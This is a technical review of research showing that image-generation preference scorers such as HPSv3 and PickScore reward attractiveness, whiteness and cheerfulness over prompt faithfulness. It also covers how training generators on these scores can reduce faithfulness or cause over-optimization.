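A bias that explains little of the variation among ordinary images can still have a large effect once a generator optimizes the score. Mannering and colleagues tested this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random starting noise to raise the picture's HPSv2.1 score. To measure the result, they trained a separate model to predict attractiveness from 0 to 1.

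After 20 adjustments, the average predicted attractiveness of 5,000 faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, which had not followed the prompt well to begin with, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so it should have penalised the faces for becoming more attractive, since this moved them further from the prompt. Instead, the average HPSv2.1 score of PixArt-α's images rose from 0.284 to 0.348, an increase of about seven times the standard deviation of the original scores.

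This is the clearest evidence in the study that a preference score can lower faithfulness. In the simple model, this prompt makes ρ negative because a more attractive face is a less faithful one. HPSv2.1 gives attractiveness more weight than the word "unattractive". In a smaller test with PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. A later section covers prompts for other kinds of unattractive image.

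Training the generator itself had a similar effect. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and a smaller, faces-only model with PickScore. In both models, predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training. The training also removed visible faults, so it improved quality in some respects.

These numbers are only as reliable as the attractiveness predictor. It agreed with the CelebA labels on 81% of test photographs, but those labels record the taste of particular annotators. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared similar predictors with the ratings of 550 people, using both photographs and generated faces. Predictors trained on the two collections that Mannering and colleagues used correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 and 0.51. For three recent commercial generators,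 the automatic scores for generated faces were on average no higher than those for photographs, or even lower, although people found the generated faces more attractive. A rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is probably too large to be only measurement error, but it does not directly measure how much more attractive people would find the faces.

### Changes in age, gender, race and clothing

A generator that optimizes for attractiveness may also change the apparent gender, age and race of the people it depicts. In the smaller PixArt-α test, according to an automatic classifier, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed became younger. When Mannering and colleagues trained the face generator on PickScore, its faces also became younger and more feminine, and many non-white faces became white.

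Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO to study these side effects, but with several scorers and three generators. In one experiment, they wrote prompts for full-body photographs of men and women doing ordinary things, such as eating pizza or riding a bike. They then used a classifier to detect nudity and other sexualised content, counting even its mildest category. Optimizing PickScore raised the share of such images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The prompts didn't ask for sexualised content, but many of these images would pass a check that looked only for the requested people and objects.

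Another experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, then optimized each picture. The table shows how many of the people a classifier labelled non-white before optimization were labelled white afterwards.

| Score optimized | Non-white people who became white |
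|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

The researchers had to search hard for this starting noise, so some pictures might have drifted back to the generator's usual output under any change. However, when they minimised the scores, the people in the pictures mostly stayed non-white, which suggests the direction of the change came from the scorers. CLIP's 36.2% shows that a scorer can have this bias without preference labels. The classifier compared each picture with average portraits of people who had stated their own race, and it may have classified changes in lighting as changes in race.

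ImageReward showed the weakest attractiveness bias in the study by Mannering and colleagues, yet it turned most non-white people white. It also changed more than 39% of women into men, whereas HPSv2.1 shifted PixArt-α's faces towards women. The different prompts may partly explain this, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scorers tend to favour men in male-dominated occupations and women in female-dominated ones. These scorers therefore reward other unrequested traits besides attractiveness, and one that seems fair on one trait may be badly biased on another.

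### Faces from finished generators

If preference training makes faces more attractive, generators should produce attractive people even when the prompt doesn't mention looks. Alvero and colleagues found that they do, using prompts that named a person's occupation, gender and ethnic or national group. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the attractiveness of faces in photographs at 3.10 on average, and rated faces from each of 23 generators between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

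But preference training cannot be the only cause. Mannering and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large among the generators developed without preference training. On Alvero and colleagues' main automatic measure, its faces scored 1.94 standard deviations above photographs, compared with an average of 1.23 across 27 generators. Faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out before the public preference datasets described earlier, scored 1.57 standard deviations above photographs.

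Young and light-skinned people are also common in the output of generators without this training. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and one other generator to make pictures of people from descriptions of their appearance. Raters judged 74% of the people to be in a younger age group and 86.5% to have lighter skin. Developers' choice of training images is a likely source, since they used the LAION predictor to help select images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The before-and-after experiments show that preference scores can push faces further in the same direction, but they don't show how much of the attractiveness of a finished generator's faces comes from those scores.

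### Adjusting the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores. They wanted a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that do not mention attractiveness, they replaced each score S with

adjusted score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

where A is the face's predicted attractiveness, and β₀ and β₁ are two constants that they fitted separately for each generator and scorer. The fitting minimised the sum of two quantities. One was the squared difference between the old and new scores, which keeps the score's useful information. The other was the mutual information between the new score and A, multiplied by a weight. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent.

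The constants were fitted on 1,000 images from a generator and tested on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction amounted to subtracting about a quarter of a standard deviation from the score for each standard deviation of predicted attractiveness. This reduced the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across five generators and four preference models, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.05.

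The correction and the test used the same predictor, so the true improvement may be much smaller. Suppose a score responds to attractiveness as people see it, and the predictor's correlation with people's ratings is 0.5, about what Alvero and colleagues found for similar predictors. Removing all of the score's correlation with the predictor would then leave about three-quarters of its correlation with people's ratings.

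The adjustment also does not correct the scores for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", where the score should fall as attractiveness rises. Mannering and colleagues tested it only on the scores of finished images, so its effect on a generator trained with the adjusted score is unknown.

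## Tests with prompts that ask for unattractive images

Most comparisons between images can't show whether a scorer rewards beauty or faithfulness, because the prettier image is often also the more faithful one, as in the MHP data. When a prompt asks for an ugly, blurred or gloomy picture, as the prompt for an unattractive face did, the more faithful image is the less attractive one, so the higher score shows which quality the scorer favours.

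### Rewriting ordinary captions

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, applied this idea to everyday scenes. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. They chose 12 visual qualities, such as clarity, lighting, colour and emotion, from VisionReward, a dataset in which people rated each quality separately. The dataset's guidelines describe what a bad image looks like for each quality. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL combined each caption with two to four of these descriptions. For instance, a caption about a pizza became a request for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of one.

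Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt, for a total of 3,000 pairs. Guo and colleagues scored both images in a pair against the rewritten prompt. The image made from that prompt should score higher, unless the generator failed to follow it. They used Qwen3-VL to determine which image fitted the prompt better and dropped ties. In 2026 they published a revised version, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, with further tests on photographs.

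### Results for the scorers

| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPS (predecessor of HPSv2) | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

The accuracy figures are easy to misread because the image from the rewritten prompt was nearly always the right answer. Guo and colleagues also give each scorer's F1 score, another measure of correct choices, and the two measures together imply that this image fitted better in about nine pairs out of ten. (BLIP's two figures don't fit this pattern, so one may be a misprint.) A rule that always picked the image from the rewritten prompt would therefore be right about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for PickScore.

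AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a fairer measure than accuracy here. It is the chance that the scorer gives the image from the rewritten prompt a bigger lead over the ordinary image in a pair where the rewritten prompt's image fits better than in a pair where the ordinary image does. A fixed rule gets 0.5, however lopsided the answers are. A constant lean towards ordinary images doesn't affect AUROC, which measures only whether the scorer's leads follow the request. Accuracy also depends on whether those leads are big enough to overcome the lean. However, AUROC relies heavily on the pairs in which the ordinary image fitted better, and this test had at most a few hundred of those.

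By this measure, PickScore and ImageReward respond to requests for unattractive images, but less than CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on captions alone. HPSv2.1 is close to chance. HPSv3 is below chance, so it tended to give the image from the rewritten prompt a larger score advantage when that image fitted the request worse. This could happen if the image looked good mainly when the generator had ignored the request.

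The good results for CLIP and BLIP show that a small model could interpret the rewritten prompts. HPSv3 builds on a larger and newer model than either, so misinterpreting the prompts is an unlikely explanation for its result. The labels are a more likely explanation, at least for the HPS family. A model that learned the HPD v2 rule against badly blurred images would give a lower score to an image even when the user had asked for the blur. But the annotators' instructions can't fully explain the results, because the annotators behind MPS had no such rule and MPS reached only 0.580.

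The people and models who judged the pairs said which image fitted the prompt, not which they liked more, so the test does not show that the preference models predict people's preferences badly. Guo and colleagues accept that the preference models find pleasing images, as their developers intended, but object to that aim.

### The model-made ground truth

Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and judged images against them, so an odd reading of a request could affect both steps. To check its judgements, Guo and colleagues had 18 people each label ten examples from a set of 40, then compared the average answers with the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. With ties removed, the model matched people 92% of the time.

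The check used only forty examples and left out images that might upset the participants, so it is weaker evidence about requests for gloomy or disturbing pictures, which were an important part of the test. In a second check, GPT-5-Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85% of pairs. Always picking the image from the rewritten prompt would have produced higher agreement, so the 85% is weaker evidence than it seems. Errors by the judge could change the order of scorers with similar results, such as PickScore and ImageReward, but they could not plausibly explain HPSv3's accuracy of 38%.

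### Results for the generators

For the generators, Guo and colleagues counted a success whenever Qwen3-VL rated the image from the rewritten prompt as even slightly closer to that prompt than the ordinary image was. They also used HPSv3 to score both images against the *original* caption, to measure how far each generator had moved away from conventional good looks. A larger fall in the HPSv3 score in the table means that the generator moved further. The last column shows BLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the rewritten prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

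| Generator | What its developers tuned it for | Fall in HPSv3 score | BLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some aesthetic tuning | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| SDXL | Base model | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 4.2 | 0.91 |
| SD3.5 Medium | Base model | 5.2 | 0.94 |
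| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | Automatic checks of objects, counts and colours | 4.9 | 0.96 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore | PickScore | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 9.4 | 0.96 |

DanceFlux did worst. On about 64% of trials, its image for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary image did. DanceFlux is Flux Dev with further training on two rewards, so comparing the two models shows performance before and after that training. The success rate fell significantly (p < 10⁻¹⁰), even though one of the rewards was the CLIP score, which did well in the test of scorers.

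The result for PickScore is more ambiguous. After SD3.5 Medium was trained on it, the images for the rewritten prompts became more attractive, with their average HPSv3 score rising from 6.5 to 10.7, but the success rate did not fall significantly (p = 0.57). The generator apparently still changed its images in the requested direction, but by a smaller amount, which a pass-or-fail count doesn't capture. PickScore also responds to such requests better than HPSv2.1, which might explain why training on it did less harm. However, this comparison rests on only two training runs, which used different generators and methods.

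The fall in HPSv3 score can mislead when taken alone. Playground 2.5's score fell slightly more than SDXL's only because its ordinary images scored so high to begin with. Its success rate was significantly lower than SDXL's.

Flux Krea did best in the Flux family, although its developers also trained it for taste. They trained it on their own team's preferences to avoid the glossy look associated with AI images. Training for a particular taste might therefore do less damage than training for an average one. However, Flux Krea started from a rawer version of Flux than Flux Dev, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this, or lighter training, may explain its better result.

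Nano Banana, a commercial generator from Google, followed the rewritten prompts best by most of these measures. Its ordinary images scored about 12.1 on HPSv3, almost the same as Flux Dev's 12.2, but its images for the rewritten prompts averaged only 2.7. A generator that produces attractive images by default can therefore still produce unattractive ones on request.

### Sad faces, photographs and paintings

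Rewriting a prompt changes many things about an image at once, so Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They had Nano Banana make pictures of happy people and then edit each one to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy version higher 81% of the time, compared with 45% for ImageReward, 30% for HPSv2 and 4% for BLIP. In one of their examples, the happy face scored 14.6 and the fearful one 10.6. An angry face need not be ugly, so these scorers seem to reward cheerfulness as well as beauty.

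DanceFlux showed the same tendency. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts with a gap for the emotion, generated an image for each of four emotions, and used BLIP to rate how clearly the face showed the emotion. DanceFlux scored lower than Flux Dev for anger (0.27 against 0.51) but higher for happiness (0.61 against 0.50).

The revised version added real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, harsh exposure and similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each of 2,928 photographs, one that mentioned the effect and one that did not. A generator made a clean picture from the second caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the first caption. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated damaged or ageing film, the gap was 13.2 points.

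This gap probably overstates the penalty for the effects themselves. The generator made the clean picture directly from a caption, so the picture may match the caption's other words more closely than the photograph does. HPSv3 may also favour generated images in general. Repeating the comparison with ordinary, sharp photographs would show how much of the gap comes from the blur and grain.

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings against captions written by a model. The average HPSv3 score was 5.86, which would rank tenth of 12 on the August 2025 leaderboard, below most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, and some paintings scored below zero. The captions were accurate enough for BLIP, a simple model, to match them to the paintings almost perfectly. Its matching score was 0.996, and fell to 0.086 when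 the researchers shuffled the captions.

The ranking is hard to interpret because only differences between scores for the same prompt have a clear meaning, and the paintings and the generators' images had different prompts. A low score for Matisse may also be a correct prediction, since many people might prefer a polished modern picture. The paintings are better evidence that HPSv3 favours conventionally attractive images than that its scores don't depend on the prompt.

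### The dispute over pleasing defaults

Guo and colleagues argue that a generator should put the user's explicit instructions ahead of general taste. They accept that an average preference exists statistically, but say that no actual user holds it. They compare a generator that beautifies everything to a machine that throws away sour pineapples even when the customer has ordered a sour one.

Guo and colleagues also argue that art once considered ugly, such as Fauvism and Expressionism, later won recognition, and that satire and protest often depend on ugliness. Negative emotions, they add, can warn people of danger and help them feel empathy. A developer may also prefer polished pictures because they protect the company's reputation, whatever the user wants. When Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea the same prompts on subjects such as war, pollution and censorship, they found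 that DanceFlux softened the criticism, yet HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 pairs.

The opposing view is that blur and muddy colour are technical faults, and that a default which pleases most people is practical. Guo and colleagues reply that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity could count as a fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose to convey motion or mood. They add that following unusual requests doesn't make ordinary images worse, and cite Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image as generators that handle both unusual and ordinary requests well.

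The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A default fills in what the user left open, but the rewritten prompts state the unattractive quality. The evidence therefore counts against overriding instructions but has little bearing on prompts that don't mention looks. A developer could still argue that requests for unattractive images are rare and that better ordinary pictures are worth some failures. Guo and colleagues do not measure how often real users make such requests, and their prompts, in which a model combined several faults, are probably more extreme than most. But Nano Banana's results suggest that developers can avoid this trade-off.

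Guo and colleagues also predict that polished generators will narrow people's taste. They expect that users will get used to polished images, that these images will fill social media, and that the next round of preference labels will reflect the narrower taste. This is plausible, but none of their experiments measures users' taste.

Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, compares preference training to the official Paris exhibition of the 1860s, which rejected work that later founded new movements. Li argues that a reward based on current taste would do the same. Li proposes constraints set by a human collaborator rather than a better reward, but these can only work if the generator obeys them. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* goes further and argues that we do not want AI to fully share human aesthetic values.

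### The opposite diagnosis

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that many preference models reward beauty too little. They say models built on CLIP and BLIP, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, give low scores to images with rich detail that the prompt didn't mention.

They trace the problem to the way CLIP compares an image with a text. As an approximation, they write

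CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. An image that shows all 4 and adds 5 more scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. If it adds 12, it scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. An image that shows only 3 of the 4 but adds just 1 scores 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. A sparse image that leaves something out can therefore score higher than a detailed, complete one. The formula is an analogy and isn't derived from how CLIP works, but it gives a testable prediction.

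Ba and colleagues had language models add detail to 800 prompts, and six generators made images from both the short and the detailed versions. The images from the detailed prompts had lower CLIP scores for every generator, and lower scores on BLIP's matching test. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the CLIP score fell from 0.356 to 0.334, while the aesthetic predictor's score rose from 6.40 to 6.70. The preference models' scores also fell, but only slightly for PickScore (21.95 to 21.85) and HPSv2 (0.277 to 0.276).

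### The two-score remedy

Ba and colleagues propose two new scores. The ICT score ("image-contained-text") measures how much of the prompt an image contains, without charging for extras. For images of low or middling quality, its training target is

target = the smaller of (CLIP score / θ) and 1

where θ is a threshold. Once an image matches the prompt well enough, more detail can't lower its target. Images from the detailed prompts get a target of 1 automatically. The HP score ("high preference") is meant to capture beauty and detail, and uses only the image. Multiplying the two gives the final reward, so an image needs a reasonable score on both.

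The training data combine pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic with a third image, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a more detailed prompt. Ba and colleagues treat the third image as the best of the three without a human vote. Experts who checked 1,000 items approved 95% of the images, but they judged whether the images met the requirements, not whether people liked them better.

| Scorer | Ranks the human-preferred image above the rejected one | Ranks the added image above the human-preferred one |
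|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% |

These results weaken the complaint about PickScore, which already gave the added image the higher score three times out of four. The new score's perfect result is also less impressive than it looks, because the added images all came from one newer generator and a model could learn to recognise their source. On the pairs with real human votes, the new score did worse than PickScore, even though its training data also included pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

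The better evidence comes from people who looked at the finished images. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on their scores and had ten annotators compare its output with the original model's on 300 prompts. The version trained on the combined score won 67% of comparisons, and the version trained only on the HP score, which measures beauty, won 71%. The version trained on the ICT score, which measures content, won only 56%, but it did best on GenEval, a set of automatic checks of objects, counts, colours and positions, scoring 0.71 against the original's 0.69. The differences are small, but training for beauty raised the win rate more than training for content did, and improved correctness less.

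The combined score could still fail when a prompt asks for an unattractive image, because the HP score ignores the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ugly image that fully matches the prompt gets 1.0 for content and 0.5 for beauty, while a prettier one that ignores part of the request gets 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying the two scores gives the prettier image 0.56 and the ugly one 0.50. Ba and colleagues did not test such prompts, but they showed examples in which training on the ICT score produced plainer images for prompts such as a single green triangle. The ICT score therefore seems to respond to some requests about style.

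### Whether both findings can hold

A preference model can make both errors because they arise with different prompts. Its score can be treated as the sum of two parts, how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks. When a short prompt leaves the details open, extra detail worsens the match but improves the looks. For PickScore and HPSv2, these two effects nearly cancelled out. When the prompt asks for blur or gloom, the faithful image matches better but looks worse, and for HPSv3 the difference in looks usually outweighed the difference in match.

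The two studies agree about the effect of preference labels, as PickScore gave more weight to looks than CLIP did in both. Guo and colleagues think this shift has gone too far, while Ba and colleagues think it has not gone far enough. Ba and colleagues also did not test HPSv3, which had the strongest bias in Guo and colleagues' study and is not built on CLIP or BLIP.

The remaining disagreement is about extra content. Ba and colleagues assume that people want a richer picture than they asked for, and their annotators' votes give that some support. But a faithful image has nothing extra that contradicts what the user wanted. Someone who asks for two boats on a river may welcome a sunset but not a third boat, and Ba and colleagues' formula for CLIP doesn't distinguish between these kinds of addition.

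## What happens when generators are trained on one reward

Most of the tests described so far show which finished images a scorer favours. Training a generator on the score changes which images it makes. To see the effect on faithfulness, researchers train a generator on one reward and check its images with a different measure. The first experiments, in 2023, often used the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so a loss of faithfulness would be no surprise. Preference models do, so they are a harder test of the claim that training on people's choices makes generators less faithful. The results for them are mixed.

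### Reinforcement learning, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applied this to image generators with a method called DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision but scores only the finished image.

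The program has to calculate how probable each step was. This is hard for a whole finished image but easy for a single step, because the next picture is usually sampled from a bell curve of fixed width, centred on the network's prediction. The program then adjusts the network so that the centre moves towards the picture sampled at that step if the finished image scores well, and away from it if the image scores badly.

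Some newer generators remove noise by a fixed calculation, with no chance involved after the starting noise. A method called Flow-GRPO adds a little randomness to each step so that the same approach works. It also compares each image with others made for the same prompt. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, used this method, and one round of their training goes as follows:

1. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, each from different noise.
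2. The reward model scores every image.
3. The program turns each score into an advantage, which is (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. The program makes the denoising steps behind above-average images more likely and those behind below-average images less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

The program does this for 48 prompts at a time and then starts again with new ones.

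Suppose a prompt asks for two boats, and a group contains only four images. Two striking images show one boat and score 8 each, while two plain images show both boats and score 6 each. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the striking images get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. Training therefore makes images with one boat more likely. If only one striking image and one plain image had shown both boats, with the same scores, the corrections would have cancelled out and the average number of boats would not have changed. As in the simple model, the result depends on whether the generator's more attractive images are also its more faithful ones.

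Because the program divides by the standard deviation, scores of 7.1 and 6.9 would have given the same advantages as 8 and 6. A group of images with nearly equal scores can therefore change the generator as much as a group with very different scores. The program also applies an image's advantage to all the steps that produced it, without identifying the step at which a boat went missing.

### Gradients through the reward model

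Reinforcement learning uses only the final score. But most reward models are neural networks, so a program can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. It can then extend this calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The result, called a gradient, shows how to adjust each weight to raise the score.

Two methods from 2023 work this way. Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Both are much faster than DDPO. DRaFT raised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster, and AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that took DDPO about 23 hours. A faster method also over-optimizes sooner, which Clark and colleagues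 see as useful because it lets researchers find a reward's flaws quickly.

The methods differ in how many denoising steps they trace the reward back through. Clark and colleagues got the best results for the computing time by using only the last step, while Prabhudesai and colleagues did better with a random number of steps, up to 50. The choice could affect faithfulness. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their training for ten steps at a time, they found that the early steps mostly determined what the picture showed and the late ones its fine detail. But training on only the last step doesn't limit the changes to fine detail, because the same weights are used at every step. Clark and colleagues found that it altered the whole denoising process.

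One of AlignProp's tests shows that a reward can override a prompt. The prompts asked for some object "and books", but the reward was higher the less confident an automatic detector was that the image contained books. The trained generator learned to leave the books out. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes the opposite effect, in which a reward for exactly two objects can make a generator draw two reliably.

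### Direct preference optimization

Diffusion-DPO, the version of direct preference optimization for diffusion models, needs neither a reward model nor new images. The program takes a labelled pair from a dataset, adds noise to both images, and measures how well the network predicts that noise. It then compares the network's errors with those of a frozen copy of the starting version. If "improvement" means the reduction in error since the start of training, then

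margin = improvement on the winner − improvement on the loser

penalty = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−k × margin)))

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with the margin in place of the difference between two scores. A larger constant k keeps the generator closer to its starting version, because the penalty becomes negligible at a smaller margin. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two improvements, so it can fall even if the network gets worse at predicting the winner, provided it gets worse at predicting the loser faster.

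Diffusion-DPO learns from existing images, often made by several generators, whereas reinforcement learning compares images made by the generator being trained. Learning from other generators' images could improve faithfulness. In the MHP dataset, where most pairs came from two different generators, annotators usually judged the more attractive image to be more faithful too. A weak generator that learns to imitate the winners of such pairs may produce images that are both more attractive and more faithful.

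### Training on beauty alone

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION predictor's score, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The generator's output changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings because the predictor had been trained on 176,000 ratings in which the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. A drawing of a horse still satisfies the prompt "horse", so this experiment could show a change of style but hardly any loss of faithfulness. Black and colleagues also chose not to study over-optimization.

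When Clark and colleagues trained the same generator on the same kind of prompts, the images improved at first but eventually became very similar to one another. They also trained a generator on HPSv2 using only the 45 simple animal prompts, and it applied the style it learned to other subjects too.

Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a more extreme collapse when they followed the gradient back through every denoising step. Within two epochs, or rounds of training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 began to produce the same image for every prompt. Following the gradient back through a random number of steps prevented this. They still stopped training at the seventh epoch, because a reward such as the aesthetic predictor's does not depend on the prompt and is learned from a fairly small dataset. They warn that past a certain score, images can stop matching their prompts, but they did not publish a measurement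 of this mismatch.

The aesthetic score alone would not have been enough to decide when to stop training. After 100 epochs on animal prompts, Prabhudesai and colleagues report average scores of 7.2 for DDPO and 8.9 for AlignProp, compared with 5.7 for the untrained generator. Scores were nearly as high for animals not seen in training. In the simple model, training on beauty alone raises faithfulness only if beauty and faithfulness are positively correlated. A generator that makes the same image for every prompt is far beyond the range where that correlation could help.

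### Preference models as the only reward

Ban, Xie and colleagues trained two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on about 10,000 prompts from users of Arena's public voting site. Each run used PickScore, HPSv3 or ImageReward as the only reward. To measure faithfulness, a vision-language model answered yes/no questions about whether an image met the prompt's requirements. The image's checklist score is the share of these questions it passes.

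The clearest loss came from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3. After 1,000 training steps, the average HPSv3 score on 1,000 new prompts had risen by 33%, while the checklist score had fallen by about 14%. The 33% is hard to interpret because HPSv3 scores have no natural zero, but the lower checklist score means the judge found less of the requested content in the images. On FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore cut the checklist score by only 1.1%.

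Ban, Xie and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind often make images look better but less faithful to the prompt. Their results on two other sets of prompts fit this conclusion less well. They tested the trained generators on their own set of 310 very long prompts, with an average of about 31 questions per prompt, and on DPG-Bench, an older and easier set. The table gives the percentage of questions passed. The last column shows how often a vision-language judge, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred the trained generator's image to the untrained one's on ordinary Arena prompts.

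| Generator | Only reward | Long prompts | DPG-Bench | Wins against untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | None (untrained) | 32.8 | 89.4 | – |
| SD3.5 Medium | PickScore | 35.3 | 89.4 | 52.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium | ImageReward | 33.1 | 89.4 | 32.8 |
| SD3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 28.1 | 87.5 | 32.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None (untrained) | 44.6 | 90.2 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 46.3 | 91.9 | 60.8 |
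| FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward | 42.5 | 91.0 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 46.8 | 90.9 | 50.7 |

Only one of the six trained generators, SD3.5 Medium with HPSv3, became less faithful on both sets. On the long prompts, its images failed about one and a half more requirements per prompt than before training. PickScore training raised the checklist score on the long prompts for both generators, and on FLUX.1-dev even HPSv3 training raised it slightly. The 1.1% fall for PickScore on FLUX.1-dev therefore becomes a gain with different prompts and a different judge. Changes this small may be noise, since Ban, Xie and colleagues give no margins of error for the checklist scores. The 14% fall for HPSv3 on SD3.5 Medium is much larger, and the long prompts show a fall of the same size.

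HPSv3 caused the worst loss, which is unexpected because it builds on a larger vision-language model than PickScore and, according to Ban, Xie and colleagues, its annotation guidelines covered faithfulness as well as beauty. But when Guo and colleagues tested scorers on requests for unattractive images, HPSv3 also had the strongest bias, while PickScore responded to those requests fairly well. A preference model's size and number of labels therefore don't show whether it is safe to train on.

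### What people thought of the trained images

A vision-language judge may weigh faithfulness differently from people, so Ban, Xie and colleagues also collected 1,899 human votes. Every comparison included an image from an SD3.5 Medium model they had trained on both PickScore and the checklist score. People preferred this model's images to the untrained generator's 55.9% of the time. Against generators trained on one reward, they preferred its images 56.2% of the time for PickScore, 63.0% for HPSv3 and 95.5% for ImageReward.

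No one compared the single-reward generators directly with the untrained one, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate that people would have preferred the untrained generator to the HPSv3-trained one about 57% of the time, to the ImageReward-trained one about 94% of the time, and to the PickScore-trained one about half the time. Training SD3.5 Medium on any of the three preference models therefore seems not to have made people prefer its images, although the models were built to predict which images people prefer.

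The ImageReward result also shows that over-optimization need not affect faithfulness. That generator passed as many checklist questions as the untrained one, but people still rejected its images almost every time. Ban, Xie and colleagues suggest that visible flaws put people off. The HPSv3-trained generator became clearly less faithful, but its popularity fell much less. The judge was harsher on it than people were, preferring the untrained generator 67% of the time. People may have given more weight to looks, or less attention to missing details, than the judge did, though only 189 of the votes concerned this generator.

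### FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

Ban, Hsu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later repeated the test on two stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. Ideogram 4 was then the highest-ranked open generator on Arena's leaderboard. The rewards were PickScore and a new preference model fitted to about 5 million Arena votes. The training method, DiffusionNFT, adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and moves the network's predictions towards the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones. It doesn't need the probability of each denoising step.

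Two vision-language judges compared each trained generator with its untrained version on 1,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained version won. For FLUX.2-dev, Ban, Hsu and colleagues tested five stages of training and reported the best.

| Generator | Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena preference model | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1 | 51.7 |
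| FLUX.2-dev | Checklist score | 36.6 | 36.7 |
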